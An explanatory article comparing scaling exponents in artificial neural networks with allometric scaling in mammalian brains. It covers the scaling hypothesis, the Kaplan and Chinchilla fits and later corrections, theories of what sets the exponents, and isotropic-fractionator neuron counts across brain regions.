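# Does scale alone explain AI progress? Scaling exponents in brains and artificial neural networks

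## What is a scaling law, and why compare brains with AI?

A scaling law is a rule that relates a system's size to another of its properties. Biologists use scaling laws to describe how the proportions of an animal's parts, including its brain, change as the animal gets larger. AI researchers use rules of the same mathematical form to predict how well an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples, will perform when they make it larger and train it for longer. Those predictions have held over a wide enough range that some researchers think intelligence requires little more than size. Both they and their critics use evidence from brains to support their views.

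### Power laws

The rule is nearly always a power law, y = k·x^a. The number a is the exponent and the number k is the coefficient.

If k = 2 and a = 1.5, then y is 2 when x is 1, 2,000 when x is 100, and 2,000,000 when x is 10,000. Any hundredfold increase in x multiplies y by a thousand. On ordinary graph paper, these points form a curve that soon runs off the page. On a log-log plot, where equal steps along either axis stand for multiplication by ten, they form a straight line that rises three steps for every two it moves to the right, so its slope is 3/2, the same as the exponent. The line is straight because taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into log y = log k + a·log x, which is the equation of a line. Raising k from 2 to 6 would triple every value of y and move the line up without changing its slope.

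An exponent of 1 means that y grows in proportion to x. If the exponent is above 1, y grows faster than x, and if it is between 0 and 1, y grows more slowly. If it is negative, y shrinks as x grows. Weighing brains in kilograms instead of grams changes the coefficient but not the exponent, because the exponent has no units. Researchers can therefore compare exponents from very different systems. The comparison can mislead, though, because two identical exponents may relate entirely different quantities.

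### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own signal if the incoming ones add up to enough. Signals pass between neurons at junctions called synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in how strongly each synapse transmits. The number of neurons varies enormously between species. At an October 2023 panel recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), Pietro Perona of Caltech gave round figures of 100 neurons for a nematode worm, 100,000 for a fruit fly, 100 million for a mouse and 100 billion for a human.

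An artificial network uses a simplified version of this scheme. Its units add up numbers, and most of its parameters are weights that multiply the signals passing between units. Training runs examples, called training data, through the network and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, which is the network's error. For a language model, the data are text split into small pieces called tokens, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, going by the figures in Gwern Branwen's essay on the model, *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

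AI parameters do seem to have been inspired by synapses, but counting one synapse as one parameter is a poor way to compare brains with AI models. The neuroscientist Tony Zador drew the parallel in Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), a podcast recording from a neuroscience conference, when he listed the ideas that AI took from the study of brains. A parameter is one stored number, which has the same effect every time and normally stays fixed once training ends. A synapse, by contrast, is noisy, its strength can change both within a fraction of a second and over months, and its effect depends on where it sits on the receiving neuron.

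Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the CBMM panel that AI has yet to make real use of rapidly changing weights because current hardware gets its efficiency by applying the same weights to many cases at once. He also thought that artificial networks store much more knowledge in far fewer weights than brains do. If so, synapse counts and parameter counts are not even roughly interchangeable. Comparing neuron counts has the same problem. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, criticizes Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for assuming in a 2024 talk that an artificial neuron does the work of a biological one. He had used that assumption to argue that a ten-layer network should be able to do any mental task a person can do in a tenth of a second.

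### The scaling hypothesis, weak and strong

The weak form of the scaling hypothesis is that more parameters, data and compute reliably improve a network's performance. The strong form, often put as "scale is all you need", is that a simple learning method becomes intelligent when researchers make it large enough. Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for a different view, attributed in the essay to DeepMind, that researchers must first work out the brain's algorithms module by module and can then enlarge each one.

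The text people cite most often on this question is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton looked back over seventy years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programmers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search and learning from self-play. Statistical methods overtook speech recognisers built around knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and learned networks displaced hand-designed edge detectors in computer vision. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because built-in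 knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to add, so researchers keep adding it until progress stalls. He attributes all of these cases to the falling price of computation, which undermines any method designed for a fixed amount of computing power.

Sutton's essay contains no formula, and it supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. He compares kinds of method, but does not claim that any existing method only needs to be scaled up. People still had to invent self-play and convolution (the reuse of one small set of parameters across a whole image). In September 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that it is "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson at all. They use massive computation, but they are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience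 to overtake them.

Branwen's essay states the strong form much more directly. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it only to predict text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen proposes that once researchers have an architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. So even in this form, "scale alone" applies only after researchers have found such an architecture.

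The argument for the proposal is based on how a model's loss falls as it learns. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings it down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, sentences have begun to make sense. After that, each gain is smaller and harder to achieve. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach roughly 0.7. Branwen reasons that the remaining gap between a model and people must consist of what the model still fails to grasp, such as physical causes or people's intentions, so a model that closed the gap would have had to learn those things.

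This is the step from the weak form to the strong one, and Branwen acknowledges that it could fail. A low enough loss might require understanding, but reaching it might take more text than exists, or the architecture might stop improving first. Falling loss also doesn't show which abilities will appear when. From a fitted exponent of −0.048, Branwen could estimate that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cut its loss by a little over a quarter, but wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do.

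Sutskever, an early believer in scaling, had moved away from the strong form by November 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, he dated the "age of scaling" to 2020 to 2025 and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said it would certainly make a difference, which is consistent with the weak form.

### How brains enter the argument

Allometry is the study of how the proportions of an organism's parts change with its size. The Santa Fe Institute workshop *Building Scaling Models of Nervous Systems II* gives as examples the relations between grey matter and white matter, between the number of neurons and brain size, and between brain size and body size. Grey matter is roughly the tissue that holds the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter is roughly the tissue that holds the long fibres connecting them.

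These relations matter to the scaling hypothesis because intelligence and size have already grown together in brains. If evolution reached human intelligence by enlarging one design, then enlargement has worked at least once, which favours the strong form of the hypothesis. Branwen makes this comparison in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, suggesting that powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. If different regions instead had to grow by different rules, or if larger brains needed new kinds of organisation, enlargement would seem to explain only part of the gain in intelligence.

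Researchers disagree about how much of human intelligence is already present in small mammals. Hinton told the CBMM panel that he had once asked the psychologist Steven Pinker whether understanding the rat completely would get us more than halfway to understanding human intelligence. Pinker thought it would get us much less than halfway, but Hinton guessed that most biologists would say most of the way. Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface".

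Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, takes the opposite view. He sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean) and argues that the steps between them are "not parametric but architectural". He holds that each level has its own way of generating and distributing the feedback signals a brain learns from, and of supplying the energy they require. If he is right, a rodent brain would never become equivalent to a primate one just by getting larger. The article is a perspective piece, and the four levels are a proposed way to read the anatomy.

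A third possibility is that the cortex is one general learning system but something else determines what it learns. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested to Patel in December 2025 that evolution may have built much of the complexity into loss functions, the measures of error that training reduces, with different ones for different brain areas and stages of development. When asked whether the cortex runs a universal learning algorithm, he said, "we don't know".

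Recorded panels have come close to asking this question. At the CBMM event, Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist at MIT, asked from the audience whether the great variety of neurons in the brain is an evolutionary by-product, and whether "just a giant cortex" would have been as intelligent. Hinton guessed that the variety helps, since evolution has had a long time to add useful tricks, but that a brain could do pretty well with far fewer types. Sutskever replied that people would very likely find many types of neuron in large trained networks if they looked. His reply matters because, if he is right, training can produce specialised parts that no designer put in. The exchange was about cell types, and nobody asked about exponents.

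Exponents did not come up at the 2024 conference either. Kim Stachenfeld said the mood at DeepMind, where she works, was to make good methods bigger and see where they level off. Alex Pouget, a theoretical neuroscientist, complained that AI researchers had taken nothing specific from the mammalian cortex, not even its cell types. According to the Brain Inspired transcript, Zador said that if scaling up current ideas is enough, AI researchers have no reason to consult neuroscience, but if progress stalls, engineers may find the missing piece themselves or may have to learn it from brains. Another panellist, apparently Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, saw no obvious limit to scaling but thought "maybe it's not just scale", because a child masters language from far fewer words than a model needs, and on about 20 watts.

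### Three kinds of exponent

The literature on brains and networks contains at least three kinds of exponent, each describing a relationship between different variables. Yet much of this argument moves between anatomy and performance as if one could be inferred from the other.

| Exponent | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Each point is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | One anatomical quantity, such as neuron count | Another, such as the mass of the cortex | Usually one species |
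| Performance | Parameters, data or compute | Loss | One trained model |
| Spectral | Rank of an activity pattern, largest first | Variance of that pattern | One pattern within a single brain or network |

To measure the spectral exponent, researchers record many neurons at once, break the joint activity down into independent patterns, and rank the patterns by how much of the variance each accounts for. The exponent describes how quickly that amount falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom. It can be measured in a single animal, so it need not involve growth.

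Branwen's comparison shows how easy it is to confuse different kinds of scaling law. The claim that powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones is about performance, while the claim that human brains look like scaled-up primate brains is about anatomy. Both may be true, but a graph of cortical mass against neuron count does not plot any measure of performance, such as error, so its slope cannot show how much ability a brain gains from additional neurons.

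Unequal growth also doesn't reliably show that scaling has failed. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents each token as a list of numbers, and engineers enlarge the network partly by making that list longer. Doubling its length doubles the size of the table in which the network stores its tokens and quadruples the size of the main blocks of parameters in every layer. These parts have structural exponents of 1 and 2, even though the network's design is unchanged. Unequal exponents across brain regions could likewise come from one plan growing larger or from a change of plan, and we can't tell which from the exponents alone.

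Whether brain regions scale differently depends on what one measures, such as volume, cell count or energy use. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, a 2007 analysis, found that larger brains use less glucose per unit volume of tissue. The exponent was almost the same, about −0.15, in many different structures, but about −1/4 in white matter. In a brain sixteen times larger, a cubic centimetre of most structures would therefore use about two-thirds as much glucose, and a cubic centimetre of white matter half as much.

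## What are the exponents of artificial networks, and what sets them?

The exponents of artificial networks also depend on what researchers measure and how. Two teams, one in 2020 and one in 2022, trained transformers to predict text and fitted power laws to the results. Their exponents for compute differ by a factor of about three, and the gap comes almost entirely from the teams' methods rather than their networks. One team assumed that loss could fall to zero and the other did not, and they counted parameters differently.

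### The first fits

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities when the other two were plentiful, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. (The exponents are negative, but researchers usually drop the minus sign.) The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

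Exponents this small mean that loss falls slowly as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

Strictly, this arithmetic applies only to the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove. Kaplan and colleagues did not include an irreducible part in their fits, so in their equations the entire loss is reducible. They wrote that performance must flatten out before loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

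Their fits also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and three larger models that came after it, the biggest with 530 billion parameters, on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

### Chinchilla and its corrections

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that those models were far too big for the amount of text they had seen. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and described their loss with one formula:

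L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. A/N^a is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. A and B are coefficients, and a and b are the performance exponents for parameters and data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with loss in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

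The formula can be used to find the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so at a fixed budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. At the best division, shifting a little compute between parameters and data gains nothing, which happens when a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b. The best N then grows as compute to the power b/(a+b). If the two exponents are equal, that power is one half, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found 0.73.

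DeepMind then tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters, was trained on more than four times as much data, and did better on nearly every test.

DeepMind's recipe held up better than its published formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours in a figure in the DeepMind paper, and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over training runs instead of adding them up. The paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published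 formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio its other two methods supported. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

The corrected values imply that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its limited parameters add 0.05 to the predicted loss and its limited data adds 0.13, while for Chinchilla each adds about 0.08. The predicted loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.97, but that removes about a seventh of the reducible loss with almost no extra compute.

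The disagreement over 0.73 and 0.50 came mostly from how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which make up the table that stores the tokens. That table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a very small model's. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's, left out the embeddings, and got a power of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

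The estimated compute exponent also depends on how the curve is fitted. With a floor in the formula, the Chinchilla results imply an exponent of 0.155 using the original values or 0.178 using the corrected ones. Pearce and Song used the same formula to simulate small models, fitted a curve with no floor, and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to what Kaplan and colleagues had reported.

| Fit to language models | Irreducible loss | Parameters | Data | Compute |
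|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | None assumed | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 |

The exponent of 0.178 in this table is larger than Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, but it describes slower improvement in total loss at Chinchilla's scale. Doubling compute cuts the reducible loss by about 12%, and fifty times more compute halves it. But the reducible loss is only about 8% of the total at that scale, so a doubling lowers the total by less than 1%, where the older fit predicts 3.4%. Nobody has measured the floor directly, and its estimate comes from extrapolating the same curve.

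*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts poorly when fitted to low-compute runs and tested on runs with fifty times the compute. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to adding the two penalties, which makes the benefit of extra data the same for a small model as for a large one. In their measurements, increasing model size and data together helped more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a further power, k, so that the exponent for parameters becomes a times k. This cut the error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on 134 of their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on Farseer, a bigger public collection.

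Getting a coefficient wrong can be expensive even when the exponent is right. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular shortcut that trains several models on equal compute and fits a parabola to their losses. In noise-free simulations with well-centred samples, the shortcut recovered the allocation exponent correctly but got the coefficient wrong. Applied to the published data behind Meta's Llama 3, it overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60%. The paper estimates the cost of this error for the largest Llama 3 model at 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million.

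### Exponents in other domains

Language models have the best-known exponents, but researchers have fitted the same kind of curve to images, video, mathematics and robots. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reprints results from OpenAI and adds its own averages from the robotics literature.

| Domain | Parameters | Compute | What falls | Floor in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
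| Language | 0.070 | 0.048 | Loss | No |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | Loss | Yes |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loss | Yes |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | Loss | Yes |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | Loss | Yes |
| Robotics, average | 0.25 | 0.14 | Failure rate | Yes |

Language is the only row without a floor, which may be why it looks like the slowest domain by a wide margin, a gap that Sartor and Thompson remark on. Pearce and Song's compute exponents for language with a floor, 0.155 to 0.178, would put it near the top of the column. The two image rows are a fairer comparison because they share a method and a measure, and their exponents nearly halve when the images get larger. This suggests that the data can change the exponent.

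The robotics figures come from a search of 327 papers, of which 13% contained some kind of scaling study. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate curve to the robots' failure rates in each study. The exponents averaged 0.28 for data, 0.25 for parameters and 0.14 for compute, although all 24 compute curves came from one paper. Using the medians, which are lower, they calculate that doubling performance takes about 24 times more data, 56 times more parameters or 736 times more compute. The data exponent was much higher for tasks like those in the training set (0.39) than for unfamiliar ones (0.16).

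These averages are rough. The authors accepted studies with only three data points, and a power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers, so it can often fit all three points exactly, whatever the true relationship is. Half the data studies covered a tenfold range or less. The averages also leave out the 13% of fits with exponents outside the range from 0 to 1, which would include any robots that got worse with scale. The robotics row shows that returns diminish in robotics too, but it doesn't show that robots learn more efficiently than language models, because failure rate and loss are different quantities.

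### A prediction from the statistics of language

Most theories attribute the power law in loss, and the exponents observed, to properties of the data. Some tie the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary, others to how often each skill is needed, and others to the spectrum of a network's internal features, a quantity that neuroscientists also measure in brains. Until recently, none had derived the exponent of a modern language model from measurements of real text.

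*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the data exponent from two properties of a body of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens falls towards its limit roughly as n^−γ. The second is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β.

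The argument is that a model can only learn a correlation that stands out from chance. In a training set of P tokens, counts of which tokens occur together carry a random error proportional to 1/√P. A correlation at distance n stands out only if n^−β is larger than that error, so the greatest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). More data lets the model use words from further back, and the remaining uncertainty falls as that distance to the power −γ. The reducible loss therefore falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), which gives a data exponent of γ/(2β) with no free parameters.

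Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained transformers from scratch on subsets of each collection. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the error ranges, for all 8 data sizes compared on WikiText and for up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories. In a second test, which was harder to pass by luck, they plotted a separate learning curve for predictions made from one preceding token, two tokens, and so on, and rescaled each curve using only γ and β. The curves were well apart before rescaling and almost coincided afterward.

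The derivation needs one further assumption, that a network learns to exploit the text within its usable distance faster than that distance grows. Experiments with contexts of up to 12 tokens support this for the transformers the researchers trained, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks. There are also two reasons to be cautious about the match. First, nobody can count every possible context, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. This makes the prediction less independent of neural networks than it sounds, although several quite different kinds of model gave the same curve. Second, the usable distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while commercial models handle contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

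### The case for fixed exponents

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that a few generic mechanisms set the exponents of present-day language models, and that changes in data or architecture alter only the coefficients. Physicists say that systems that differ in their details but share the same exponents belong to the same universality class. Their position paper builds on three earlier studies, each proposing one mechanism.

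The mechanism for training time involves softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Once a model gives the next token a fairly high probability, raising it further takes ever larger changes in the scores, while the signal driving those changes shrinks. According to Liu and Gore, the loss then falls as training time to the power −1/3, whatever the training text. Training time is the number of training steps, weighted by the size of each step. If a model is trained on each token only once, more steps mean more data, so the data exponent is also about 1/3.

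A network's size affects its loss through width and depth. A network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere, and the resulting error shrinks as one over the width. The layers of a trained transformer mostly make similar small corrections, so their errors average out, and this part of the loss shrinks as one over the depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. In a network of the best shape, width and depth each grow as the cube root of the number of parameters, so the parameter exponent is 1/3. With the parameter and data exponents both at 1/3, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 1/6 when compute is used optimally, so halving it takes 64 times more compute.

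These numbers are close to the corrected Chinchilla values of 0.348, 0.366 and 0.178. Liu and Gore also examined Pythia, a family of public language models. They let the exponent for training time vary in four of the models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. But for most of their fits, they fixed the exponents in advance, adjusted the coefficients and the floor, and excluded runs with too little training. Good fits with fixed exponents show that one third is compatible with the results, but other values might fit nearly as well. Liu and Gore concede that Pythia's range of sizes is too narrow for them to conclude much about width and depth.

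Other results fit the idea that only coefficients change. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs on a different web corpus, with the two exponents constrained to be equal, and got 0.353. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. Their optimal size and amount of data grew with compute at about the same rates as for ordinary models, but at any compute budget they needed 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla recipe prescribes.

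Liu and Gore's mechanisms imply that the exponents for parameters and data should be equal, but models that combine text with sound or images fit this prediction less well. Czech and colleagues cite a model of interleaved audio and text in which one exponent is 1.56 times the other, and a model trained on several media in which the ratio is 1.91. They note that other published ratios reach 2 or 3. Either those models lie outside the universality class or the fits are unreliable. The second is quite possible, given the history of the Chinchilla fit.

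### What would settle it

Cagnetta and colleagues, like Liu and Gore, expect a broad class of deep networks to share one exponent on any given text, with architecture changing only the coefficient. They disagree about whether the exponent differs between texts. Cagnetta and colleagues predict about 0.14 for WikiText and about 0.19 for TinyStories, while Liu and Gore predict that both should approach 0.33.

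Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, softmax has little effect, and the statistics of the text could set the exponent. Later, when the predictions are more confident, the one-third law would apply. If so, a single long training run should start at the slope that γ and β predict and then steepen.

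The floor may again explain part of the gap. On a log-log plot of total loss, the slope at any point is the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If half the loss is reducible, an exponent of 1/3 looks like 1/6, which is within the range that Cagnetta and colleagues predict. Their rescaling test used total losses without subtracting a floor, while Liu and Gore subtract a fitted one. Nobody has shown that this explains the gap, but it can't be ruled out because the two analyses treat the floor differently.

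A decisive experiment would train the same network on several texts whose γ and β are known beforehand and differ widely, continue training until its predictions are confident, and treat the floor the same way in every fit. Exponents that stayed apart in the predicted order would count against the universality hypothesis, while convergence on one third would mean that the statistics of language matter only early in training. Training on repeated data would be another test. Cagnetta and colleagues' argument depends on how much distinct text the model has seen, because a second pass over the same text does not reduce the random error in its counts. Liu and Gore think additional steps could keep lowering the loss even on reused text, once the dataset is large and varied enough.

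What sets the exponent matters for the scaling hypothesis. If the exponent depends on the text, better data could make every later increase in scale help more. If generic mechanisms set it, better data and better training methods lower the curve without making it steeper, and a steeper curve would require a different kind of network. Lowering the curve is still valuable, and is one form of what researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Liu and Gore give the example of Muon, a newer training algorithm that appears to speed up learning by a constant factor and leave the exponent about the same.

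### From loss to abilities

Even a perfectly known exponent would not be enough to predict what a model can do. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored 43.6% without examples in the prompt, compared with Gopher's 29.5%. But it did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and its unprompted text was about as toxic. With only two models to compare, some of those four declines may be noise. The models also differed slightly in their training data and methods.

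The connection is loose partly because loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text depend on spelling, grammar and common phrases, and very few depend on, say, a step in a logical proof. A model could become much better at proofs with hardly any effect on its average loss, or slightly worse at them while the average improved.

Tests also combine errors differently. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with the same probability. It completes the task 12% of the time at 90% accuracy per token, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. An ability measured this way can therefore seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying skill has been improving steadily.

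Some skills may still arrive in steps, though. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, models a dataset as many separate clusters, each of which requires its own rule. A few clusters are huge and most are tiny, with sizes that follow a power law. A model that learns the largest clusters first gains one rule at a time, so when it gains a skill depends on how common that skill is in the data. The total error, which is what the exponent describes, still falls smoothly because it is the sum of many small steps. The theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5, larger than any fitted to a language model so far, and Brill has tested it only on simulated data with a simple learning method. But it shows that a smooth power law is compatible with abrupt gains in particular skills.

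Sartor and Thompson found some direct evidence in robotics of abilities that are absent at small scale and appear at larger scale. In 10 cases among 125 studies of model size and 18 among 275 studies of data, the smallest version of a system never succeeded at a task but a larger one sometimes did. There was no clear pattern in which tasks were affected. The true share could be higher, because researchers tend to leave out tasks on which their robots always fail.

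## Do different brain regions grow with different exponents?

Brain regions grow with different exponents, but the size of the difference depends on what researchers measure. In most mammals, the cerebral cortex gains mass much faster than it gains neurons as brains get larger. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, also gains mass faster than neurons, but by a smaller margin. White matter outgrows grey matter in both structures, and the difference is greater in the cortex. However, the cortex and cerebellum gain neurons at almost the same rate, and most regions have nearly the same exponent for energy use.

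### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

Anatomists used to count the neurons in thin slices of tissue and multiply the resulting density by the volume of the whole structure. Neuron density varies within a structure, so the totals were unreliable. Published densities for the human cortex ranged from under 9,000 to over 48,000 neurons per cubic millimetre.

Most newer figures come from the isotropic fractionator, a method that avoids the unevenness by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid. *All brains are made of this* (Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes the steps. Researchers preserve the brain, cut out the structure they want to study and grind it up in a salty detergent solution, which breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei gives the number of cells. The researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei are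 evenly spread, count those in a few small samples under a microscope, and scale up to the full volume. They then use an antibody to label NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of nearly all neurons but not of other cells. If the liquid holds 100 million nuclei and 40% of them carry the label, the structure had 40 million neurons and 60 million other cells.

The count takes about a day and agrees well with careful sampling of intact tissue. It misses the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, which are large neurons that lack NeuN. But they are outnumbered at least 700 to one by granule cells, the cerebellum's tiny and most common neurons. A bigger limitation is that grinding destroys all information about each neuron's position, shape and connections.

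### Mass and number of neurons

Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compiled cell counts for 41 species, from shrews and mice to giraffes and humans. They divided the brain into the cortex, the cerebellum and the "rest of brain", which runs from the brainstem up to the striatum, and treated the olfactory bulb, which processes smell, separately. They fitted each structure's mass as a power of the number of cells in it.

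| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Most other mammals | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of cortex | Neurons in cortex | 1.688 | 1.087 |
| Mass of cerebellum | Neurons in cerebellum | 1.296 | 0.976 |
| Mass of rest of brain | Neurons in rest of brain | 1.400 | 1.400 (shared fit) |
| Mass of any of the three | Non-neuronal cells in the same structure | 1.020 | 1.020 (shared fit) |

The third column leaves out a few groups with different exponents. In shrews and moles, the exponent for the cerebellum is 1.028, close to that of primates. In even-toed hoofed mammals, such as pigs and giraffes, the rest of the brain gains mass even faster than it would with an exponent of 1.400.

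In a typical non-primate lineage, then, ten times as many neurons make the cortex about 49 times heavier, the cerebellum 20 times heavier and the rest of the brain 25 times heavier. The last row of the table helps to explain why. Each structure's mass grows almost exactly in proportion to its number of non-neuronal cells, most of which are glia, the cells that support and insulate neurons. Glia must therefore stay roughly the same size while neurons, including their branches and fibres, get larger, and cortical neurons enlarge fastest. Mota and Herculano-Houzel estimated from a mathematical model that the average mass of a neuron varies more than 500-fold across structures and species, while that of a glial cell varies only 1.4-fold.

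Some differences in the table are more certain than others. In non-primates, the exponent for the cortex clearly differs from the other two, but the error ranges for the cerebellum and the rest of the brain overlap. In primates, whose neurons stay small as the brain grows, even the cortex and cerebellum are hard to tell apart. Related species also share much of their evolutionary history, so they are not independent data points. When researchers corrected an earlier primate fit for this, the exponent for the rest of the brain rose from about 1.2 to 1.4. All of these counts come from one group of collaborating laboratories, which keeps the method consistent, but any bias in it would affect every row.

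### Cortex and cerebellum gain neurons together

Scaling between brain regions looks different when both axes are neuron counts. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, fewer than a fifth of the brain's total, while the cerebellum has about 69 billion and the rest of the brain about 0.7 billion. Larger brains do devote more of their mass to cortex, and this has encouraged the idea that brain evolution was mainly a matter of adding cortex.

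Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compared the structures directly.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Primates | Hoofed mammals | Most other mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in cortex | Neurons in rest of brain | 1.391 | 1.852 | 1.053 |
| Neurons in cerebellum | Neurons in rest of brain | 1.315 | 1.632 | 1.154 |
| Neurons in cerebellum | Neurons in cortex | 0.867 | 0.904 | 1.066 |

None of the exponents in the bottom row differs significantly from 1. Across the whole sample, mammals have about four more neurons in the cerebellum for every extra neuron in the cortex. The cortex gets heavier relative to the cerebellum because its neurons enlarge faster, so its growing share of brain mass does not mean a growing share of neurons.

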